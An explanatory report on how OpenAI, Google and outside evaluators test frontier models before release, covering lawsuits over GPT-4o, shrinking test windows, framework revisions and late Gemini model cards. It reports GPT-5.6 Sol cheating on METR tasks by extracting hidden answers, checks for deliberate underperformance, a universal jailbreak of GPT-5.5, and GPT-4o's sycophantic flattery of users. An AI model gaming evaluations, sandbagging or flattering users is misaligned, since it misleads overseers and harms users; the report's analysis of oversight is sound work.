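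By the start of December 2026, no court had decided whether OpenAI was liable. On 30 January, San Francisco judge Stephen M. Murphy ordered that the California cases, including the Raines', be coordinated, over the objections of one plaintiffs' lawyer. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts 12. The coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), paused the cases until a trial judge was assigned. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a related suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

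Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases on 16 October, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general had filed their own suits two days earlier. The families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) on 1 December.

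### Would a longer test have covered these harms?

Even with more time, the tests that staff had to squeeze into that week would probably not have revealed the problems the families describe. OpenAI designed the Preparedness Framework for catastrophes, which it defined as events that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. None of its four areas covered self-harm or emotional dependence. Persuasion came closest, but OpenAI measured it by whether GPT-4o could change people's political opinions. With another month, the team could have run more hacking tasks and recruited more biologists, and the advisory group could have had more time to read the results, but none of this would have tested how the model treats a suicidal teenager over several months.

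Such harms call for a different kind of test, in which the tester plays a distressed user through a long conversation. The Raines' lawyers found some evidence of what this test might have shown. It comes from OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a later model. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, GPT-4o scored 100% on instructions for self-harm when testers sent one harmful prompt at a time, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts.

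This would reconcile OpenAI's claim that GPT-4o passed its mental health tests with the families' claim that the tests were inadequate. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". However, the two scores may not describe the version launched in May 2024, because OpenAI had changed GPT-4o since then, including with an overly flattering update in April 2025. One set of prompts may also have been harder than the other. If the comparison is roughly right, though, the design of the test mattered more than its length. A team that had automated such a test in advance could have run it within a crowded week.

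The families have a better argument if the deadline also compressed the rest of the safety work. Red teamers did examine self-harm and the model's tendency to seem human, but the Raines allege that Altman refused to give red teaming more time. They also allege that the rush produced contradictory rules for the model's behaviour. On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced its guidelines with the Model Spec. By the family's account, OpenAI had previously instructed the model to refuse to discuss suicide, but now instructed it to give users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation", but also not to encourage or enable self-harm. More time might have exposed a conflict between these instructions. However, a company could also choose them deliberately, because abruptly ending a conversation with a suicidal person has its own risks.

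Part of the problem appeared in early testing. OpenAI reported in the system card that some testers used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." The company said these cases seemed benign and that it would study emotional reliance further. It gave emotional reliance no risk rating, so even a worrying finding would not have triggered the framework's rule against release.

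OpenAI also had eleven months between the launch and Adam Raine's death to test longer conversations and change the model. The family alleges that it loosened the rules again in February 2025 by removing self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The May deadline can't explain that decision, or why the company had not fixed the weakness in long conversations by the following spring.

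## Did testing time keep shrinking, and what does that cost?

OpenAI's testers had up to six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with the company's new model in April 2025. Testing time has not shrunk steadily since then. The independent evaluator METR had four weeks with GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and two weeks with a successor that November. The harm from a short review is harder to establish, because it depends on what testers would have found with more time and whether the company would have acted on it.

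### The Financial Times report

After the GPT-4o launch, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company would allow more time for future tests. On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was allowing less time. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the report, eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate OpenAI's models.

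OpenAI was about to release o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* relays a report that GPT-4 was tested for longer than o3, and that GPT-4's testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. A person familiar with o3's testing said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," and called the new approach reckless.

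The two-month detail is the best evidence in the report that time matters, but it is weak. The retellings omit what the capabilities were and why finding them took two months. The testers may have searched all that time because the capabilities were well hidden, or they may not have reached that item on their list until the ninth week. In the second case, a shorter, better organised review could have found them too.

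The six-month figure is plausible, since OpenAI had shared GPT-4 with Microsoft by the summer of 2022 and did not announce it until March 2023. But those months are a poor example of careful testing, because they include Microsoft's unapproved test in India. GPT-4's testers also started without a Preparedness Framework, while o3's testers could reuse tests from several earlier models. Some of the drop from months to days must be due to that experience.

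According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a former technical employee also called it bad practice for OpenAI to test earlier checkpoints instead of the version that users get. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may well be true, but outsiders can't compare the two.

Another complaint concerned fine-tuning models to look for their worst case. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Readers can partly check this in OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, which, The Decoder notes, mentions a biological task that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve but gives no such result for newer models.

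City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* goes further, reporting that some researchers think OpenAI no longer rigorously tests for risks such as biological weapons. This seems too strong as a description of o3. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* states that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the Preparedness results and found that neither model reached the "High" threshold in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement. The sources had better grounds for saying that OpenAI had left out the most demanding version of the biology tests.

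### OpenAI's case for automated tests

OpenAI's main reply was that automation had made its tests faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no common standard required fine-tuning.

OpenAI made the longer argument on 15 April, four days after the newspaper's report and one day before it released o3. It wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a revision of the 2023 policy, that better reasoning methods let it improve models with less new training, so it could release them more often and needed tests that could keep up.

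OpenAI divided its capability tests into two kinds. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests that serve as proxies for a dangerous ability, each with a warning score set in advance. "Deep dives" are slower and can include expert red teaming, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators. They are meant partly to check that the automated tests measure the right thing.

Every model the policy covers goes through the automated tests before release, and the Safety Advisory Group reads the results. If no score reaches its warning level, the group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend nothing more. It can ask for a deep dive if it wants more evidence. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the revision, that it would continue to do deep dives, but the policy has no timetable for them.

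Automation helps with part of the problem, because a computer can run hundreds of hacking tasks overnight and repeat them on every checkpoint, which no team of people could do. But it relies on the automated scores rising before the danger does, and a skilled attacker may get more out of a model than the tests do. OpenAI acknowledges this, calling any one-time measurement "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It says it will reassess its tests as techniques improve, so some review has to continue after release.

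The revision also narrowed the role of fine-tuning. OpenAI used to plan for it generally, but now gives it as an example of what to do when it will release a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and alter the model. For other models, it tests a version that almost never refuses a request. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad overall to see the update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He has a point about fine-tuning, because a version that doesn't refuse reveals abilities the model already has, but not those an attacker could add with more training.

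OpenAI made two other cuts relevant to earlier releases. It gave less priority to the safety drills, which it had included in the 2023 policy partly as a check on commercial pressure, and said it would rely on continuous red teaming instead. It also removed persuasion, the only area in which GPT-4o had scored above "low", from the framework. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that it could handle the risk through usage rules and investigations of misuse. One outside researcher told Goldman and Kahn that removing it was reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure before release.

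Critics objected more strongly to a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must confirm the rival's release, announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions make the clause less of a loophole than some critics suggested, though OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met most of them. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure more sensible but says the policy isn't much of a commitment, because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

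### Testing windows since GPT-4

Evaluators' reports and system cards give more reliable dates than anonymous sources, but they mostly cover when outside testers had access. A developer may test a model for months before then, so the table lists internal and external testing periods in separate columns, with dashes where information is missing.

| Model | Release | Developer's own testing | Outside testers' access |
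|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Up to six months (Financial Times) | METR: — |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | One week for the final Preparedness tests | Red teamers from early March; METR and Apollo Research after launch |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | — | METR: — |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | — | METR: one week, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | Days (Financial Times) | Less than a week for some testers (Financial Times) |
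| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | — | METR: four weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | — | METR: two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | — | AI Security Institute: at least six hours of expert red teaming |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 (limited preview) | "Multiple weeks" on safeguards | METR: — |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | — | AI Security Institute: — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | At least four weeks | — |
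| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | — | METR: — |

METR's testing time did not shrink steadily. METR received GPT-4.5 a week before release and had GPT-5 for four times as long. OpenAI released o3 between the two, and METR said it had less time to test o3 than some earlier models, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that o3 would have scored higher with more testing effort, so the results probably understated what the model could do. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

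The number of days of access can also be misleading. METR published a log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second checkpoint was the final one, and on 12 November that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results. METR collected its main results again and sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. Although it had two weeks of access, it had only two days between the bug notice and the draft, and a week between the notice and publication.

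METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, and the week it had left may have been enough to show that. But some checks were incomplete. METR read 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and hoped to cover all its main tests in future. It also couldn't compare its own software for running the model with OpenAI's in a fully fair way, but it attributed this to infrastructure rather than the deadline.

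But METR could do more in each day than before. It allowed the model up to 32 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, its highest limit so far. Seven months earlier, in a discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a commenter had defended a limit of 2 million but acknowledged that it might be out of date. The limits aren't strictly comparable, because METR's setup for the later model used more tokens per action, but two weeks of testing in late 2025 probably covered more than two weeks in 2023.

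For the 2026 models, outsiders often had better access, but how long they had it is harder to find. METR (2026) received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning. It still could not reliably measure the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden answers, so the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. More days with the same tasks would not have resolved this, because METR needed harder tasks that the model couldn't cheat on, and those take time to build before the model arrives.

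Reviews also need time at the end to retest fixes, as the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's cybersecurity safeguards in general, in six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer doesn't attribute this to a lack of time, but a company that leaves no time for a second round of tests will likewise know about a weakness and have only its own evidence that the fix worked.

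The figures for OpenAI's own testing in 2026 are minimums. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes "multiple weeks" of finding and fixing weaknesses in the safeguards. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began. Test results did delay the release of GPT-6 Astra, and its four-week figure runs from the warning about the model's hacking ability in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) to the launch described in the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

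### More releases, and the same few testers

Models now come out too quickly for a developer to give each one a six-month review before starting on the next. In 2025, OpenAI released o3 48 days after GPT-4.5, GPT-5 113 days after that, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max another 104 days later. In 2026, it released GPT-6 Astra 69 days after beginning the limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Testing can last longer than the ten weeks between releases because a company can review several models at once. Closely related models can also share much of the work. But the same specialists may have to read all the results, and a problem in one review takes their attention from the others. A company that wants to release more often without shortening its reviews therefore needs more staff or better tools.

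Outside evaluators have even less slack. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its limited capacity may lead it to measure some models well after release and to skip others. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluation reports between November 2025 and late June 2026, a period that includes the release of GPT-5.5. METR was doing other work in those months, including a broader risk assessment in February and March.

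METR now proposes to examine how developers handle AI internally: what incidents they have had, whether their agents could cause serious harm unnoticed, and how much AI is speeding up their research. These reviews depend less on any one launch date, so they suit a company that releases models frequently, but they provide less assurance about a particular model that is about to be released.

### An illustration of what a short test can miss

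Suppose a model has a dangerous capability unknown to its testers, who would take 60 days on average to find it. The 60 days is an assumption, though it roughly matches the two months in the account of GPT-4. Suppose also that their chance of finding it each day stays the same, however long they have already searched. The chance that they find it within *t* days is then 1 − exp(−*t*/60).

| Days of testing | Chance of finding it | If automation makes testing four times faster |
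|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11% | 37% |
| 14 | 21% | 61% |
| 28 | 37% | 85% |
| 180 | 95% | Over 99% |

On these assumptions, automation helps a lot but does not make up for the lost months. To have the same chance in 7 days as in 180, testers would have to work about 26 times faster.

The calculation probably overstates the benefit of automation, because it assumes that the search for every kind of capability speeds up equally. Automated tests look for capabilities that someone has already thought to measure. If only half of hidden capabilities were of this kind, and people had to find the rest at the old speed, the chance of finding a given hidden capability in 7 days would be 24% rather than 37%. Some tests also have a minimum length, so biologists couldn't finish a month-long laboratory study in a week even with four times as many computers.

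In other respects the calculation is too pessimistic about short tests. Testers learn from earlier models, so on the first day they will look for any capability the last model almost had. A company can also assign more testers. Experts who know what they are looking for can find some weaknesses quickly, as the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 shows. The formula also covers only the search before release, whereas developers can keep testing a model afterward and withdraw it if they find a problem. But users have the model by then, and one of them may find the problem first.

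A discovery is useful only if someone recognises the problem and persuades the people in charge to act, which the formula also assumes. Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI's testers sensed a problem, but the company released the model anyway.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By April 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. The latest made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update got through the company's review.

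OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People often like agreement. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The review included automated tests, safety tests, hands-on testing by experienced staff and a trial with a small group of users. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

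OpenAI then chose to trust the scores over the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI doesn't say how long the review lasted or blame a lack of time. A longer trial might have made matters worse by collecting more approval from users who enjoyed the flattery. Extra time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to investigate why its testers were uneasy, and perhaps to write a test for what they had noticed.

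This weakens the case OpenAI had made for automation ten days earlier. The revised framework concerns catastrophic risks, which this update did not obviously raise, but the method was similar. Automated tests provide most of the evidence, and people check that those tests measure the right things. In this case the people checking had doubts, but OpenAI gave the scores more weight. The update also weakens the defence that testers can safely use a checkpoint because it is nearly identical to the final model. OpenAI had thought the change too subtle to announce in advance, but afterwards concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

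OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is a tester's judgement. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, for some releases, an earlier trial with volunteers. The sycophancy tests might run in a few minutes, but the volunteers would need time to use the model and report back.

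## Why did Google's safety documents come after its models?

OpenAI published a system card for o3 on the day it released the model, so critics of its hurried tests had a report to examine. Google published its first card for a competing model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the same day, 16 April 2025, but people had already been using that model for three weeks. The card was late mostly because Google had labelled the model "experimental" and published cards only when a model left that stage. It is less clear whether Google had also released the model before finishing its tests for dangerous capabilities. Later cards do not seem to have had the same delay, since most of those that can be checked came out on release day.

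### Twelve weeks to a full report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025, saying it beat rival systems on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that week that the announcement did not mention safety. Within days, Google made the model available to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions according to TIME.

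On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that a report and model cards were "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published a model card, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). That February, the company had said in a statement on responsible AI that it regularly published such documents (Google, 2025).

The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), came out 22 days after the model's release and was seven pages long. It gave five automated safety results, each as a change from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the rate at which the model broke content rules in text fell by 3.6%. Google said the main safety limitations were that the model refused too often and sounded "preachy". The card listed tests under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which cover weapons, hacking and other severe risks,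 but gave no results.

Those results appeared on 28 April, 34 days after the release, in a longer version of the card. Google had found that the model did not reach any of its critical capability levels, but did cross an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. The full technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), bears the date 17 June, 84 days after the release. (Fortune later put it in late June.)

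The cyber alert is a good argument for publishing sooner. If Google had that result by 25 March, it waited nearly five weeks to share a warning that security staff elsewhere might have wanted. If Google did not yet have the result, it released its most capable model without knowing how close the model was to a level that its own policy treats as dangerous.

### How a label set the deadline

Google used three labels for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It published no model card while the model was "experimental", a card when it was in "preview", and a technical report once it was "generally available". Google publishes one technical report per model family. According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that experimental releases let Google release a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before the production launch. Google would then publish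 a card describing the tests it had already done.

When Doshi gave this explanation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available to all of Google's free users, so the trial was limited only in name. The explanation would make some sense for a trial in which a few hundred volunteers used a model that would change the next month, because a detailed report would soon be out of date.

The model did not change when Google relabelled it. In a footnote to the 9 May edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google explained that the model it had been calling "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" was the one it now called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The card published in April therefore described the model people had been using since March, and Google could have published it, or a rougher version, in March.

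Google had some reason to worry about publishing rough results. In the May edition, it had recalculated the model's score on a test of AI research skills. The summary table gave an average of 0.73, on a scale where 1 matches a good human solution, but the text further down still put the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance. Mistakes like this are easy to make in a hurry, but they are also easy to correct in a dated document, and Google treated the card as one from then on.

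A model that never leaves the experimental stage may not get its own model card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists the company's cards with their dates, has none for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, its release was experimental only. Google did include some of 2.0 Pro's test results in the card for 2.5 Pro, as a comparison.

Google's current framework, from April 2026, partly closes this gap by requiring the company to assess a new frontier model before its first external deployment, regardless of its label. The rule covers only testing, so Google can still choose when to publish its safety documents.

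### Had Google finished its tests?

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested that the April card might have been thin because Google either had not finished its safety tests or had adopted a policy of withholding the results until all users had the model (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Doshi's account supports something like the second explanation, but both could be true.

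Google maintained throughout that it had tested the model before release. In a statement on 2 April, the spokesperson mentioned development evaluations, which staff run during and after training, and assurance evaluations, which people outside the model's development team run to inform the release decision. The spokesperson did not mention the dangerous-capability tests.

Google went further in the April card, writing that its evaluations and red teaming, including Frontier Safety Framework tests, took place "prior to release." It also said that its Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance body, had looked at the assurance results and made the release decisions. This is decent evidence that the review was not bypassed, because the card describes a body with authority using test results to make a decision.

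But it isn't clear which release Google meant. The card was for the "preview", so if Google meant the preview's release, a test that staff finished in early April would also have come before it. By 9 May Google had removed the words "prior to release" and moved the dangerous-capability tests to their own section. That may have been ordinary editing, as the new edition had to cover two versions of the model.

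The new section also explained why Google had expected the model to be safe. Google sets each alert threshold well below the corresponding critical level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay under the critical level. By this reasoning, its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence about Gemini 2.5. Google could therefore have released 2.5 Pro based on the older model's results and run the new tests afterwards without breaking its policy at the time.

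The assumption held in this case, since 2.5 Pro crossed one alert level but no critical level. But it is a weaker basis for a release when the new model is much better than the old one, as 2.5 Pro was. Google says it also tests after exceptional jumps in capability. It explained in the June report that it ran its full set of tests on 2.5 Pro because the model had improved markedly across the board over 2.0 Pro.

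Google probably finished its ordinary content-safety tests before 25 March, but its dangerous-capability tests may well have been incomplete. Dates for the individual tests would settle this, but Google has not included them in the cards or the June report.

The evidence that outside testing came late is stronger. Google told TIME that it shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute only after the March release. In its June report, Google described several weeks of testing by outside groups, but they tested the version dated 6 May, six weeks after the public first got the model. Some groups may have started earlier, because Google had mentioned external testers in its model card by 28 April. The testers' findings were fairly reassuring. For instance, those who role-played planning a chemical or biological attack found the model's steps too broad to enable one. But the findings could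 not have influenced the March release decision, and Google acknowledged that the outside groups did not test the final version either.

For the 6 May version, Google itself repeated only some of its tests. It reran part of the cybersecurity set because of the alert, and it checked child safety. For the other severe risks, it relied on the March version's results. This approach is reasonable for a small update, provided that someone has checked that the update is small.

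### Did the delay break a promise?

Within days of the release, critics accused Google of breaking a promise. Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and cited the White House commitment on publishing safety reports. That commitment covers Gemini 2.5 Pro on any reading of its phrase "the current industry frontier", because Google was advertising the model as better than any rival's. A Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

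The dispute resurfaced on 29 August 2025, when 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust". They came from the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures, and included the former defence secretary Des Browne. The campaign group PauseAI UK produced their letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), and its volunteers asked their MPs to sign. The letter now lists 63 names. It relies on the Seoul commitments, in which Google had also agreed to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models.

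The letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timeline for future safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and say when they tested it. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company also said its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers".

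Google can defend the timing of the report because neither set of commitments contains a deadline. The lawmakers also weakened their case slightly by writing that only a "minimal" card had appeared a month after release. That card came out after three weeks, and Google had published detailed results by the end of the fifth week.

The complaint about outside testers is harder to answer. Fortune asked in April whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, and Google did not say. It named the AI Security Institute, along with Apollo Research and two other firms, only when TIME asked in August. Google had promised to explain this but didn't for five months. Its reply was also somewhat misleading, because readers would naturally take the phrase "as part of our development process" to mean that the institute had checked the model before its public release.

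It is unclear whether Google broke its promise to assess risks before deployment, because the question about its tests remains unresolved. Under the Seoul text, companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so late outside testing alone would not break the promise. But if Google relied on Gemini 2.0's results for the severe risks, it assessed the new model for those risks only indirectly.

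### Late and missing reports elsewhere

OpenAI had published a safety report late before Google did. It released deep research, a tool that writes long reports from web sources, in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. OpenAI said it had done rigorous testing, and it gave Transformer some information about the testing on request.

Other developers fell short in different ways that year. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. But Kahn and Nolan noted that OpenAI was promoting it as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had shown some risks, though not enough to prevent its release. A model that is less capable than its developer's best can still be more dangerous than the last one the developer reported on. Meta published a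 model card for Llama 4, but researchers criticized it for being as short and lacking in detail as Google's.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and TIME reported at the end of August that the company had yet to publish any safety report for it. xAI's card for the model bears the date 20 August, so TIME may have missed it, but even that was about six weeks after the launch.

OpenAI and Google gave different reasons for their missing or late safety documents. OpenAI said its model was not a frontier model, and Google said its model was experimental. The promises allowed both reasons because they let developers decide which models were significant and when a release was complete.

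### Later Gemini cards

Google's list of model cards can be used to check whether the delay persisted. The list mostly gives the date of each card's latest update, which makes it less useful for older models. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows 27 June 2025, more than two months after its first card. A card last updated on release day must have existed by then, so a matching date is good evidence that the card was on time, but a later date doesn't show whether the card was late. Dashes mark missing information.

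| Model | First release | Date of card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 (experimental) | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 (preview) | — | — |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | — | 19 February 2026 | — |
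| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | None |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | — | 21 July 2026 | — |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Mid-August 2026 | 13 August 2026 | Little or none |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | — | 13 October 2026 | — |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | By 28 October 2026 (selected users) | None listed by 5 November | At least 8 days |

Google was still promising a report for 2.5 Flash in mid-April, according to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025). The dates for the 2026 Flash models come from *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026), which counts from 19 May to 2 September.

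The improvement had begun by 1 August 2025, four weeks before the lawmakers' letter, so the letter can't have started it. The criticism that spring may have helped, and the European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models, which took effect on 2 August, may have too.

Google published a card for each of four Flash models in 106 days, which also shows that frequent releases need not make documents late. However, these are the smaller, cheaper Gemini models, and there may be less to report about them. As of June 2025, Google's outside testing programme had not covered any Flash model. Shao reports that the flagship Pro model had meanwhile been delayed repeatedly.

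A model card published on time may still leave out a good deal. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, full dangerous-capability results now go into separate safety reports, and the cards contain summaries. Staged releases also still leave room for argument about when a card is due, as with Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google first opened only to selected users.

### Bard and the people who reviewed it

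Google had used a similar argument about labels two years earlier for Bard, the chatbot it built in response to ChatGPT and later renamed Gemini. Bard's own reviewers had advised against launching it.

In January 2023, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Google had declared a "code red" over AI products and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms. According to a company presentation that the *New York Times* reviewed, Google was pushing the groups that review its technology for fairness and ethics to approve AI products faster. It also planned to find ways for product teams to conduct their own reviews, and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

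Shortly before Bard's public launch that March, Google asked employees to try it. One called it "a pathological liar". Another said its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said its scuba diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death. These comments come from internal discussions that Bloomberg obtained for an investigation drawing on accounts from 18 current and former workers. Insurance Journal also ran the investigation, as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

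Members of Google's AI governance team wrote in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. Their leader, Jen Gennai, overruled them, according to InsideHook's summary of a Bloomberg story, *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a “Pathological Liar”*. The New York Times reported that two Google reviewers had tried to stop a chatbot launch in March because they believed the chatbot produced inaccurate and dangerous statements (reprinted in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*). Bloomberg and the Times were probably describing the same review.

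Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone and that senior leaders from other groups had made it. Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel told Bloomberg that the company was continuing to invest in the teams that apply its AI principles. In these replies, neither of them disputed that the reviewers had advised against the launch.

Gennai later gave a fuller defence, saying that Bard was a preview and that the usual review steps were not typical for demonstrations. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* quotes an anonymous former employee who rejected this and claimed that managers had refused a closer look at Bard's data because Google was losing to ChatGPT. Google answered that these were old claims reflecting one former employee's view, and that they misrepresented how it launches products. Google's reply is a fair reason to discount the anonymous account of what managers said, but a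 poor answer to the wider story, for which Bloomberg had many more sources.

People examined Bard and reached a conclusion before the launch, so the review was not bypassed in the ordinary sense, but their conclusion wasn't binding. In 2023, Gennai used the "preview" label to justify a lighter review of Bard. In 2025, Google used the "experimental" label only to justify publishing Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety documents later, and insisted that it had tested the model as usual.

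Wired interviewed more than 50 current and former Google employees for a March 2025 article about the company's race to catch up with OpenAI, according to Quartz. One of them, Sissie Hsiao, who ran the Gemini app, said she had asked for "quality over speed, but fast". Transformer quotes Wired's finding that several reviewers had quit because they felt Google had not fully addressed their concerns about launches. It adds that Google's trust and safety teams later created new roles.

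Wired published that article in the same week as Gemini 2.5 Pro's release, so it could not have covered the late card. No Google employee except Doshi and company spokespeople seems to have spoken publicly about the delay since, so it is unknown whether the safety staff wanted to publish in March and had to wait for the label to change, or were still waiting for their own results.

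## Can a safety review now stop a release?

Google launched Bard in 2023 although its own reviewers had advised against it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the next month, because the model fell short in safety tests. So a review can now stop a release, but the developer still decides how much weight to give the results. Other delays in 2026 are harder to attribute to a review, because security incidents or commercial plans could also explain them. The law adds some outside pressure, since California requires the largest developers to follow their own published policies and the European Union requires safety testing.

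### Four weeks for GPT-6 Astra

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced this the next day, citing a few days of internal tests and expert judgement.

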